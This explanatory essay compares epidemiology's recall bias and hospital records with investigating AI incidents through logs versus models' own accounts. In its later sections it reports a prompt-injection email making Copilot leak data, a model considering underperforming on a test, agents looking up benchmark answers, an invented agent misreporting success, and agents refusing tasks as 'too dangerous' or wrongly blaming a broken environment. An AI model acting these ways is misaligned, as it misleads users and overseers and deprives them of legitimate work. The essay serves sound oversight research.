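# Should AI audit logs replace models' own accounts when incidents are investigated? The comparison with hospital records and recall bias

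## What is recall bias, and why do hospital records reduce it?

Recall bias is error that arises when people with and without an outcome, such as a disease, remember or report past exposures with different accuracy. An exposure is anything that might have caused the outcome, such as a drug, an infection, or an X-ray. Epidemiologists often address this bias by looking up exposures in hospital records instead of relying on patients' memories.

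People who investigate AI incidents seem to face a similar choice. Suppose an agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) deletes files it had no permission to touch. The investigators can collect the model's self-reports, meaning any statements it makes about its own actions, beliefs or reasons, during the run or later. Or they can read the log, meaning any record that the model, the software around it or an outside system makes while the AI system runs. Whether they should use the log instead of the model's account, as an epidemiologist would use the hospital record, depends on why the hospital record helps, which is not simply that records are more accurate than memories.

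### Working backwards from the disease

In the early 1950s Alice Stewart, a physician at Oxford, set out to find what caused leukaemia in children. The disease is so rare that she would have had to follow an enormous number of healthy children before enough of them fell ill. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I* (Bithell, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes how she instead obtained the death certificates of children who had died of cancer, matched each child with a healthy one of the same sex and date of birth from the same area, and had medical staff interview both mothers. This was a case-control study, which compares people who have the outcome (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls), looking back for exposures that are more common among the cases.

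In the 1,299 pairs that Stewart's team analysed, 178 mothers of cases had had an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 93 mothers of controls.

The odds ratio is the usual measure of such a difference. For *a* exposed and *b* unexposed cases, and *c* exposed and *d* unexposed controls, it is (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*), or *ad*/*bc*. Stewart's figures give (178/1,121) ÷ (93/1,206), which is 2.06. A value of 1 means that the exposure is equally common among cases and controls. When the disease is rare and the study is free of bias, a value of 2 means that exposed people have roughly twice the risk of unexposed people.

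Many doctors did not want to believe that a valuable diagnostic tool was giving children cancer. But the epidemiologist Richard Doll also publicly pressed a serious objection, that the two groups of mothers in the survey might not remember hospital visits equally well. A woman whose child has died of leukaemia has more reason to go over her pregnancy than the mother of a healthy child.

Objections of this kind multiplied as case-control studies became popular. A survey by Fletcher and Fletcher, cited in Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), found that the share of articles in three leading medical journals reporting such studies rose from 2% in 1956 to 8% in 1976. According to Vineis, in *History of bias*, epidemiologists spent much of the 1970s arguing over whether to trust them, and the arguments produced catalogues of the ways a study can go wrong. Sackett's became the best known.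 In its example of recall bias, 28% of mothers whose pregnancies had ended in fetal death or malformation reported drug exposures that neither earlier interviews nor health records supported, compared with 20% of mothers whose pregnancies had ended normally.

So both groups made mistakes, and plenty of them. The eight-point gap is what does the damage.

### Even and uneven error

Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurately a source, whether a person or a paper record, reports exposures. Sensitivity is the share of true exposures that the source reports, so a source that leaves exposures out has low sensitivity. Specificity is the share of non-exposures that it correctly reports as absent, so a source that lists exposures that never happened has low specificity. Barry (2001), in *Contrasting Treatments of Recall Bias in Two Epidemiological Settings*, stresses that researchers must measure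 both separately for cases and for controls, because errors that differ between the groups can distort the comparison. Error is differential if its size or direction depends on the outcome, and non-differential if it is the same in both groups. Recall bias is differential error that comes from memory or reporting.

Suppose a study has 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, and 200 people in each group had an exposure unrelated to the disease, so the true odds ratio is 1. When interviewed, the cases report 90% of their exposures because they have been thinking hard about their illness, while the controls report 70%. Nobody reports an exposure that did not happen. The interviews therefore yield 180 exposed cases and 140 exposed controls. The resulting odds ratio is about 1.35, which makes a harmless exposure appear to raise the risk by about a third.

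If the study replaces the interviews with a record that lists 70% of exposures in both groups, it counts 140 exposed people in each group and the odds ratio returns to 1. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for an exposure that does affect risk, with a true odds ratio of 2.

| Source of the exposure data | Cases: exposed / unexposed | Controls: exposed / unexposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
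| Truth, harmless exposure | 200 / 800 | 200 / 800 | 1.00 |
| Interviews (90% and 70%) | 180 / 820 | 140 / 860 | 1.35 |
| Record (70% and 70%) | 140 / 860 | 140 / 860 | 1.00 |
| Truth, harmful exposure | 333 / 667 | 200 / 800 | 2.00 |
| Interviews (90% and 70%) | 300 / 700 | 140 / 860 | 2.63 |
| Record (70% and 70%) | 233 / 767 | 140 / 860 | 1.87 |

In the harmless case the interviews are more accurate overall, finding 320 of the 400 true exposures, while the record finds 280. But the interviews give the wrong answer and the record gives the right one, even though it misses as large a share of exposures as the worse of the two groups of witnesses. If *p* is the true share of exposed people in both groups, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the sensitivities among cases and controls, and there are no false reports, the study finds an odds ratio of (*s*₁/*s*₀) × (1 − *s*₀*p*)/(1 − *s*₁*p*). When the two sensitivities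 are equal, this ratio is 1, the correct value for a harmless exposure, whether they are both 95% or both 30%.

Error that affects both groups equally still distorts the result. In the last row, the record shrinks a true odds ratio of 2 to about 1.87. If the record also lists an exposure for 5% of the people in each group who never had it, the figure falls to about 1.66. With a yes-or-no exposure, this non-differential error normally pulls the result towards 1, so it can hide a real effect but, chance aside, will not create a false one, whereas differential error can do either.

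This protection applies to comparisons between groups. Knowing that records are equally incomplete for everyone doesn't help establish whether one particular woman had an X-ray, since hers may be among the three in ten exposures they omit. Investigators of a single AI incident are mostly in the same position, so they need a log to be complete as well as consistent across cases. The concern about witnesses applies to them directly, because a witness may give a different account after a known bad outcome than after a good one.

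Real data are messier than the example, partly because nobody has the "truth" rows. Barry reanalyses a Swedish study of induced abortion and breast cancer that had both interviews and national abortion registry records for the same 829 women. The interviews gave an odds ratio of 0.95, one and a half times the registry's 0.63. Cases reported 79% of the abortions that the registry held for them (19 of 24) and controls 73% (43 of 59), a small gap in the expected direction. More of the discrepancy came from eight women, seven of them cases, who reported an abortion that the registry lacked.

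Seven women with cancer reported abortions that the registry did not list. Critics of the study thought that hardly anyone would report an abortion that had not happened, which would mean the registry had missed these seven. If one counts every woman whom either source lists as having had an abortion, the odds ratio is about 0.82, and the interviews overstate it by about 16% instead of 50%. The numbers are small, and all of these ratios are very uncertain. Still, the size of the recall bias in this study depends heavily on how far one trusts the registry, because comparing interviews with a record measures errors of memory only to the extent that the record is right.

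### Why people misreport

The best-known cause of recall bias is that people who have fallen seriously ill search their past for an explanation. They also tend to fill in questionnaires more fully and accurately than people with milder complaints, as Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021) point out in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*. These patients are doing what the researcher asked, so the distortion comes from controls who do not try as hard.

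Searching memory for an explanation can also produce errors. Sackett describes a study in which 58% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis said that one parent had had arthritis, while 42% of their unaffected siblings said so about the same parents. Publicity can suggest the explanation. The Catalog of Bias entry *Recall bias* cites the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which began with a fraudulent claim that the vaccine caused autism. Parents whose children were diagnosed with autism after the publicity were more likely to recall that the signs had begun soon after the injection than parents of similar children diagnosed earlier.

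Forgetting becomes recall bias when one group has more reason than the other to try to remember. Without that imbalance, even severe forgetting mostly weakens a result. *Maternal infections and medications in pregnancy* (Bonaventure, Kane and colleagues, 2023), a British study of childhood cancer, found that more than two in three mothers failed to report a drug their doctor had prescribed, but the differences between mothers of children with cancer and mothers of controls did not run consistently in one direction.

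People's wish to look good also distorts their answers. Leviton (2018) reports in *Biases Inherent in Studies of Coffee Consumption in Early Pregnancy* that about 20% of pregnant women who say they do not smoke have a smoker's level of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in their blood or saliva. Psychologists divide this tendency into impression management, where the speaker knowingly misleads others, and self-deception, where the speaker believes the flattering version. An interviewer cannot easily tell the two apart. Sackett's catalogue adds a related bias, "obsequiousness bias", in which subjects change their answers towards what they think the investigator wants to hear.

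The wish to look good can bias a study even if only the healthy group misreports. Barry discusses a Dutch study in which women with breast cancer reported more past abortions than controls did, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.9. Among younger mothers, the odds ratio was 14.6 in the largely Roman Catholic southeast and 1.3 in the more liberal west. No plausible biological difference between the regions would explain that gap. The researchers concluded that healthy women, who had no illness to make them search their past or speak frankly about it, had underreported their abortions. Barry calculated that if just eight of the 775 control mothers who denied having had an abortion did so falsely, the unadjusted odds ratio would drop from 1.79 to 1.35 and would no longer be statistically distinguishable from 1.

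### When a record is a remedy

Sackett advised keeping interviewers unaware of who was ill, interviewing people before they had a firm diagnosis where possible, setting objective criteria for what counts as an exposure, and getting information from independent sources that memory cannot affect. Siltari and colleagues likewise prefer hospital or national registries because whether the data exist does not depend on the patient's condition or memory. Both arguments require that the illness did not influence the record, but not that the record be especially accurate. This means that someone made the record at the time of the exposure without knowing the outcome, and that any errors in it are unrelated to the outcome.

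The first condition rules out forgetting and later reinterpretation. Oqba, Cascant Ortolano and colleagues (2025), in *The association between air pollution exposure and childhood cancer*, reviewed 23 studies, 19 of them case-control studies. Several met this condition because they did not interview parents. One Californian study took each mother's address from the birth record and estimated the air pollution there. The addresses had been recorded before any child had leukaemia. A hospital record can still contain recall bias if a doctor made it by taking the patient's history after the diagnosis, because it then depends on the patient's memory.

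People who make a record before the outcome usually don't know what the outcome will be. A radiographer who notes down an X-ray of a pregnant woman cannot know which child will fall ill years later. Not knowing the outcome is still a separate condition, because people return to records later to complete or search them, and by then they may know who fell ill. Sackett uses the term "exposure suspicion bias" for what happens when investigators know that someone is ill and so look harder for the suspected cause. Doctors already suspected radiation as a cause of thyroid cancer in children. In one series of 36 patients, routine questioning and records showed earlier irradiation in 28%, and an intensive search raised the figure to 47%. In another series, of 22 patients, the figure rose from zero to 50%. The extra findings may all have been true, but a study that searched this hard for its cases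 and only routinely for its controls would still have produced a large, spurious association, even if every file was accurate and complete.

The calculation depends on the third condition, which the other two do not guarantee. According to Vineis, information bias arises when error in classifying people by exposure is not independent of their classification by outcome, or vice versa. This can happen regardless of what anyone knew or intended. For example, if a woman with a difficult pregnancy sees her doctor every week, her notes will list more of her infections and prescriptions than the notes of a woman who went twice. If children who later fall ill are also more likely to have come from difficult pregnancies, the notes will be fuller for cases than for controls, even though everyone who wrote in them did so on the day, without knowing what would follow. Blank entries cause similar trouble,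 because a missing value may mean that the result was normal, that nobody took the measurement, or that somebody took it and did not write it down.

An investigator can check the first two conditions by finding out who made the record and when. Checking the third requires a second source for both groups. Oqba and colleagues describe a French study of leukaemia in which mothers of cases reported living near a petrol station or garage more often than mothers of controls. Using business databases, the researchers could confirm a nearby petrol station for 54% of the cases and 52% of the controls. Confirmation was poor but similar in both groups, which suggests non-differential error.

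Stewart's survey was tested in a similar way. Her team checked the mothers' accounts against the radiology records of the clinics concerned. Such a check can rule out an X-ray that never took place, but it is less useful for finding one that a control mother forgot to mention. Scepticism persisted, partly because a cohort study had failed to find the association. According to Bithell and colleagues, a hospital-based study by Brian MacMahon largely settled the objection about memory. Its design avoided recall bias altogether, and it found similar results. Doll eventually accepted that the X-rays were probably a cause of the cancers, partly because the cohort study had come to look doubtful and had been too small to detect much anyway.

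## How accurate are hospital records when compared with memory and with observation?

Epidemiologists test memory with validation studies, in which they ask people about an exposure, check the same people's records, and count how often the two agree. To calculate sensitivity and specificity from those counts, they must treat one source as the truth, and they usually pick the record. They need to justify that choice, because researchers who filmed or shadowed clinicians and then read their notes found that the notes left out much of what had happened and included examinations that nobody saw.

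### Mothers and their doctors' notes

In the British childhood cancer study, Bonaventure and colleagues had both interviews and family doctors' notes for the mothers of 1,624 children with cancer and 2,524 controls. The interviews took place on average about six years after the birth. Among control mothers whose notes recorded influenza in pregnancy, 17.5% reported it in the interview. For urinary infections, the figure was 35.7%. The percentages were slightly higher among mothers of children with cancer, at 25.0% for influenza and 40.6% for urinary infections.

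On these figures the mothers forgot most of their infections. Yet they also reported these two infections far more often than their doctors had recorded them, although the notes held more infections overall. Among controls, 5.7% of mothers reported influenza and 1.6% had it in their notes. For urinary infections the figures were 10.4% and 5.0%. The two sources mostly picked out different women:

| Infection (control mothers) | In both sources | Interview only | Doctor's notes only |
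|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 7 | about 135 | 33 |
| Cystitis or kidney infection | 45 | about 215 | 81 |

Seven of the 40 women with recorded influenza mentioned it in their interviews. About two would have done so by chance if the interviews had been unrelated to the notes.

A doctor's notes record an infection only if the woman went to the doctor and the doctor wrote down a diagnosis. If she recovered from influenza after three days in bed without seeing a doctor, the notes won't show it. The interview depends on what she remembers years later and on what she thought she had, which may have been a heavy cold. The sensitivity calculation nevertheless treats the notes as correct and counts the 135 or so women in the middle column as mistaken. If the mothers' reports were treated as correct instead, the same table would give the notes a sensitivity of about 5% for influenza and 17% for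 urinary infections.

How much the mothers forgot depended on the drug or illness. Control mothers reported 80% of recorded prescriptions for anti-epileptics and barbiturates, which people tend to take for long periods, but under 10% of those for penicillin. Ten of the eleven whose notes recorded chickenpox remembered it.

Bonaventure and colleagues found no sign of the over-reporting that epidemiologists have long suspected among mothers of sick children. For influenza, specificity was 94.5% among both the mothers of cases and the control mothers. The closest to an exception was the category of "other" infections, where 8.3% of the mothers of cases and 6.6% of the control mothers reported one that the notes lacked. Small differences like this can change the odds ratio, which for that category was 0.91 from the notes and 1.15 from the interviews, although neither figure was statistically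 distinguishable from 1.

Across all the drugs and infections, odds ratios based on the interviews were between 26% lower and 26% higher than those based on the notes. Equal error in both groups would normally have pulled the interview ratios towards 1, but most were further from 1 than the ratios from the notes. The researchers took this as a hint that the error differed between the groups.

### A prescription is not a dose

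The notes also recorded more prescriptions than the mothers reported. Doctors had prescribed antibiotics to about a third of the mothers, but only one in eight mentioned any. Bonaventure and colleagues thought forgetting was the most likely reason. But a prescription shows what a doctor ordered, which may differ from what the patient took.

*The Baby Hearts Study* (McCullough, Dolk and colleagues, 2019) compared mothers' own reports, pharmacy data and maternity records for 286 mothers of babies with congenital heart disease and 966 controls in Northern Ireland. Among the controls, 105 women reported taking antibiotics in the first three months of pregnancy. Pharmacy data showed antibiotics for 140 women in that period, and maternity records showed them for 13.

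The maternity records probably did so badly because midwives asked only about current medicines, at an appointment 10 to 12 weeks into the pregnancy. A woman who had finished a course of antibiotics in week six could truthfully answer that she was taking nothing. The pharmacy data may have overstated use. Prescriptions are free in Northern Ireland, so some women may have collected antibiotics and not taken them, and some people there are known to collect antidepressants for somebody else.

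McCullough and colleagues concluded that there is "no gold standard" for measuring medication in pregnancy. For antidepressants and asthma drugs, they preferred the women's own reports as the main measure and used pharmacy data to check for recall bias. This reverses the usual remedy of relying mainly on records. They had some grounds for doing so, since agreement between the sources on medicines did not differ significantly between cases and controls.

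### Night shifts and the payroll

Payroll data come closer to a true standard. *Validity of self-reported night shift work among women* (Vestergaard, Haug and colleagues, 2024) studied 225 Danish hospital employees with breast cancer and 1,800 without. A questionnaire asked whether they had ever regularly worked at least three nights a month, and the study compared their answers with day-by-day working hours from the payroll. The hospitals had collected the payroll data before anyone was diagnosed and for reasons unrelated to cancer.

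Of the 58 patients whose payroll records showed night work, 50 reported it, a sensitivity of 86.2%. Among controls, 374 of 464 did, or 80.6%. Specificity was 82.6% for patients and 83.7% for controls.

Researchers can use such figures to correct a study that has only questionnaires. Suppose that *T* people out of *N* were truly exposed, and that the questionnaire has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*. The number who report exposure, *R*, is made up of true reports and false ones:

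*R* = *sT* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *T*)

Solving for *T* gives the corrected count:

*T* = (*R* − (1 − *c*)*N*) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Vestergaard and colleagues applied this correction to a hypothetical study with 6,000 cases, 6,000 controls and an odds ratio of 1.12, the figure from a large pooled analysis of night work and breast cancer. In the hypothetical study, 1,695 cases report night work, so the corrected count is (1,695 − 0.174 × 6,000) ÷ (0.862 + 0.826 − 1), or 946. For controls, the count falls from 1,560 to 905. The corrected odds ratio is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.16.

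More than half of the apparent extra risk comes from slight differences between the errors made by patients and controls. Those differences could be due to chance, because few patients had worked nights. The gap in sensitivity was 5.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.8 to 16.0.

The payroll was also incomplete, since it went back only to 2007 and covered only work for Denmark's public hospitals. The questionnaire asked about night work "ever". A nurse who worked nights in the 1990s and days since then could truthfully answer yes, but the analysis would count her answer as a false report. This may have happened to some of the 218 controls who reported night work that was missing from the payroll.

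The wording of the question may also affect accuracy more than the illness does. Vestergaard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with payroll data, in which hospital staff chose their usual work schedule from five options. Their answers had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 92%, a bigger improvement than the gap between patients and controls.

### How large is recall bias?

The dispute over induced abortion and breast cancer produced evidence of both strong and weak recall bias. *Induced Abortion and Risk for Breast Cancer* (Rookus and van Leeuwen, 1996) reported an odds ratio of 14.6 in the mainly Catholic southeast of the Netherlands, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 120. The estimate looks less solid in light of the raw counts. Among younger mothers in the southeast, 12 women with cancer and one control reported an abortion, compared with 23 women with cancer and 22 controls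 in the west.

The Netherlands had no complete abortion registry for the period, so Rookus and van Leeuwen could not check the women's accounts of abortion against records. They tested their suspicion on contraceptive pill use instead, comparing how long each woman said she had taken the pill with her prescribers' records. Controls in the southeast reported an average of 6.8 months less use than the prescribers' records showed, and controls in the west 0.5 months less. The two regions hardly differed among women with cancer. Healthy women in the southeast therefore did seem to underreport their pill use, but this is only indirect evidence about how they reported abortion.

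*Breast cancer and abortion* (2004) later supported the same conclusion with much more data. In it, the Collaborative Group on Hormonal Factors in Breast Cancer reanalysed 53 studies from 16 countries. It separated studies that recorded information on abortion before the diagnosis (44,000 women with breast cancer) from studies that asked afterwards (39,000). In the studies with earlier information, the relative risk after an induced abortion was 0.93, which showed no sign of harm. The studies that asked afterwards gave substantially different results, which the group called misleading. It thought that women with breast cancer might have been more willing than others to disclose an abortion.

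A study of Chinese women found very little recall bias. *Breast cancer in relation to induced abortions* compared what women reported about induced abortion when they joined a cohort with what they reported in a later case-control study. The two answers agreed for 87.9% of cases and 84.7% of controls. The later answers gave a relative risk of 1.06, and the earlier ones gave 1.03. This comparison would not detect a woman who concealed an abortion both times, but her first answer could not have been affected by a diagnosis she had not yet received. Perhaps these women had less reason to conceal abortions than those in the Dutch southeast.

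Evidence on X-rays, the exposure in Stewart's survey, is also mostly reassuring. *Association of ionizing radiation dose from common medical diagnostic procedures* (Pasqual, Turner and colleagues, 2020) cites a thyroid cancer study in which patients' accounts often disagreed with their medical records, but no more often for cases than for controls. The accounts and the records gave similar estimates of risk.

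Pasqual and colleagues could not check participants' reports against medical records in their own study of lymphoma. Participants had agreed to let them see records only at the hospital that recruited them, and many childhood X-rays were probably on paper charts elsewhere. The result needed checking because people who reported any X-ray or scan appeared to have about half the lymphoma risk of people who reported none. The researchers could explain this only by confounding, some unidentified bias or chance.

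Recall bias therefore ranges from negligible to large enough to create an association. It seems to depend on the subject, the setting and the question, so an investigator has to measure it each time.

### Clinicians' notes against what observers saw

Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, screened 5,260 references and found only 11 studies that compared direct observation of clinicians with an indirect source, such as medical notes, patients' reports or the clinicians' own accounts. The accuracy of notes varied widely from one clinical action to another. The evidence on clinicians' own accounts was too weak to support a conclusion.

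More recent studies have used cameras. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside visits on surgical ward rounds at two hospitals. Senior clinicians picked out 1,230 points that could seriously affect a patient's progress if nobody wrote them down. The notes recorded 67.6% of these points correctly, omitted 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. One patient said on film that she still felt nauseous, but her notes recorded that she denied nausea and was feeling well. In another case the team decided to remove a urinary drain, but the notes contained an instruction to leave it in.

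Interns wrote these notes during or soon after the conversation, so forgetting over months or years cannot explain the errors. Interns' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and more time in the job made no difference. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so notes written in ordinary practice may be less accurate.

Clinicians also often leave out of their notes what they didn't think to ask about. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) recorded 49 primary care visits in the US veterans' health system for *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*. Psychological or social problems were covered in 92% of notes when the clinician brought them up, but in only 45% when the patient did.

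The opposite error, an entry for something that did not happen, may be harder to spot because the page looks complete. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) sent trained observers to shadow nine emergency doctors through 180 consultations. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. Observers ticked off each physical examination as it happened, and the researchers listened to recordings to check which symptoms came up.

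Doctors typically documented asking about 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system, but the recordings supported five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems documented. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical examinations that they could have seen. The researchers resolved doubtful cases in the doctors' favour.

Part of the gap comes from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which doctors entered in just over half of the consultations. The researchers read it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Leaving those statements out raises the confirmed share from 38.5% to 54.2%.

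Berdahl and colleagues point to US government health insurance, which has tied doctors' pay to what they document since 1995, and to electronic records, which let doctors fill in a normal examination automatically. Weiner and colleagues also suspect templates, because nearly half of the notes in their study contained information that did not appear in the recorded visit. Treloar and colleagues point out that copying and pasting can carry a mistake from Monday's note into Tuesday's. Anyone who reads both notes may take the repetition for confirmation.

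The study by Berdahl and colleagues was small, and its observers, most of them students, may have missed examinations that another doctor would have noticed. Even so, records of abdominal or genital examinations were much less reliable for some patients than for others. Only 3 of 55 documented examinations lacked support when patients came in with abdominal or urinary complaints, compared with 13 of 39 when they came in with chest pain or breathlessness. Medical notes used in research can therefore contain differential error even if no patient's memory played any part in them.

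Records in a single hospital can also differ. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (2026) compared patients' clinical notes with their drug charts. The charts contained allergy information for 94.3% of patients but the notes for only 25.0%, so a researcher who read only the notes would have found nothing about allergies for three in four patients.

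### The note and the access log

All these errors arose in text that clinicians wrote or approved. Electronic record systems also automatically record who opened or changed each record, and when. Ordinary users normally cannot edit this access log, so it is useful when someone suspects that a hospital changed a patient's notes after a complaint.

But the access log covers only what happened inside the software. In the case of the nauseous patient, it might show which intern saved the entry and when, but not what the patient had said. If a doctor documents listening to a patient's lungs, the log can establish only that the doctor entered those words.

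Weiner and colleagues used data from the record system to study how promptly clinicians finished their notes. They could calculate the share of notes each clinician had completed within 24 hours, and saw no clear relationship between promptness and quality. But they could not tell from the data how long anyone had worked on a note.

Payroll and pharmacy data, like access logs, are fairly dependable about the transaction they exist to track, such as a paid shift or a collected prescription. Researchers make errors when they treat the transaction as something else, such as counting a collected prescription as a swallowed pill, or when they assume that the system covered every place where the event could have happened. A clinician's note may describe the event the researcher wants to know about, but its accuracy depends on the clinician's attention, honesty and habits. AI logs also mix automatic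 entries with text that a person or a model wrote, and the two need different checks.

A record of either kind is a second imperfect source. Researchers can measure its errors by directly observing a sample of cases, as Berdahl and Treloar did, and then correct the remaining records with the formula that Vestergaard and colleagues used for memories. The correction works only if the sampled cases resemble the others.

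Error rates show how far to trust a particular entry in a single patient's record, even though there is no total to correct. In Berdahl's study, when a patient came in with an abdominal complaint, the documented abdominal examination had nearly always taken place. An ear, nose and throat examination listed in the same patient's notes probably had not taken place, because observers found no support for 27 of the 33 such entries.

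## What does an AI system's log record, and which parts are the model's own words?

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to correct the shop's Sunday hours in an online business directory. The agent consists of a language model, a browser, and a connecting program known as a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests and sends back the results. An invented run might go like this:

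1. The owner types the request and gives the new hours.
2. The model writes some reasoning. The directory's form won't accept an edit without a phone number, so the model plans to copy one from the bakery's old website.
3. The model writes a tool call, asking the scaffold to submit the form with the new hours and the old number. In the box for explaining the edit, it puts "Corrected Sunday hours".
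4. The scaffold submits the form, and the directory replies that it has received the edit.
5. The model writes a closing summary, telling the owner that the Sunday hours are now correct.

A week later, customers who call the bakery reach a stranger. The closing summary doesn't include the phone number, but the tool call does, and the reasoning includes an explanation for it. The directory's edit history shows when the number went live and whether anyone has changed the listing since.

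| Step | Who composes it | Where a record may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner | Scaffold's log, developer's servers |
| Reasoning | The model | Developer's servers, sometimes a summary in the scaffold's log |
| Tool call | The model | Scaffold's log, developer's servers |
| Result | The directory | Scaffold's log, developer's servers, directory's edit history |
| Closing summary | The model | Scaffold's log, developer's servers, owner's screen |

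*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts everything in this table as part of the log, along with metadata such as timestamps and error codes. For an investigator, who wrote an entry matters more than where it was stored.

### Three kinds of record

The model writes its reasoning, its closing summary, and any explanations it leaves in other systems, such as the note in the directory's form. Coding agents leave similar notes, called commit messages, with each change they make to a program. All of this text is self-report. An investigator who reads the model's reasoning instead of its later answers is still relying on the model's own account, though an earlier one.

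The earlier account does have an advantage. The model wrote its reasoning before anyone submitted the form, so it could not have been explaining away a wrong number that nobody had yet noticed. It wrote the closing summary after acting, when it already had a result to present. But both accounts, like a clinician's note, contain only what the author put in.

The scaffold works more like a hospital's access log, automatically saving each tool call, its result and the time. The model writes the tool call, and writing it is also how the model acts. If the log contains a call to submit the old phone number, the model made that call, whatever it wrote before or afterwards. The call doesn't prove that the request succeeded, just as a prescription doesn't prove that anyone took the pills. The scaffold's copy of the result shows only that the directory acknowledged the edit.

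Captured events also include only what the scaffold handles. If an agent runs a script that alters 200 files, the scaffold may save the command and the script's printed output, but not the 200 changes. Dubois and colleagues describe some test set-ups that separately record file operations and network requests.

Outside systems keep records that neither the model nor the scaffold writes, such as network traffic, bank transactions or a website's edit history. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The operator of such a site can keep its own copy of the submission and compare it with the developer's transcript.

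If the agent used the owner's account, the directory's edit history may not distinguish the agent's edits from the owner's. The history also contains the model's own note, "Corrected Sunday hours". If an investigator finds the same words in the transcript, both copies come from the model, so one doesn't corroborate the other.

### Which records point to which causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes running from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. They propose three kinds of cause for AI incidents:

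- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include its training, its scaffold, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every use.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools, and the information the agent encountered.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues mean flaws that show in the agent's output, and do not assume that it thinks as a person does.

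All three could apply to the bakery. A scaffold that submits forms without asking the owner is a system factor, a form that requires a phone number is a contextual factor, and copying an old number without checking it is a cognitive error.

To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs covering every component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of its tools. According to them, the user's prompt helps identify contextual causes, and the scaffold's logs help identify system factors. In the activity logs, only the metadata and the model's responses, actions and reasoning help with all three kinds of cause. The model writes most of that material itself, and Ezell and colleagues warn that its written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions.

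Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A record of the email and Copilot's output would establish what Copilot read and did. To choose between the two explanations, an investigator would also want Copilot's reasoning, and would then be relying partly on a self-report.

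Some causes of incidents don't appear in the log of any single run. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes to training, which each seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem. A transcript of a flattering conversation would not show this. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record what changed in each version and, when an incident is serious enough, to let investigators rerun the same version with the same settings.

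A transcript can miss details that would be useful to an investigation, such as what was in a shopping basket before and after the agent used it. A browser agent's saved screenshots may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs by default for an initial period, whose length they don't specify, and extend it if an investigation begins. The period should be longer where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, for instance when an agent can spend money through a user's account. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could request the redacted material.

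### What logs reveal that outcomes hide

Most tests of agents record only whether the agent succeeded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which that was misleading. In some, the tool calls show that agents solved cybersecurity puzzles by finding the answers in online write-ups. In others, they show that agents asked to fix a program looked up a later version of its code that already contained the fix.

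In another case, the only evidence was the model's own words. OpenAI's o3 model considered in its reasoning whether to underperform on a test, then answered honestly. Its actions and score would have been the same if it had never raised the idea, so an investigator who trusted only captured events would miss that it had. Accepting the reasoning as evidence, however, means trusting the model's self-report.

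Logs can also show that a failure came from the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which 13 models acted as airline customer service agents. The score was the share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts. The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged less than 2% on the flawed tasks.

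Models with good scores also had problems that the scores didn't show. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often.

Few people could read so many transcripts, so researchers use other AI models to search them. Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step method: define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, refine the question, build an automated scanner, check it against human labels, and then use its results. They applied it to a cybersecurity test on which AI agents had scored unexpectedly low. When they read a sample of transcripts themselves, they found agents refusing steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal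 to persistent refusal.

Some agents gave up after writing that the task was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The researchers counted these cases as indirect refusals. A reader who believed the agents' explanations would have attributed the failures to the test.

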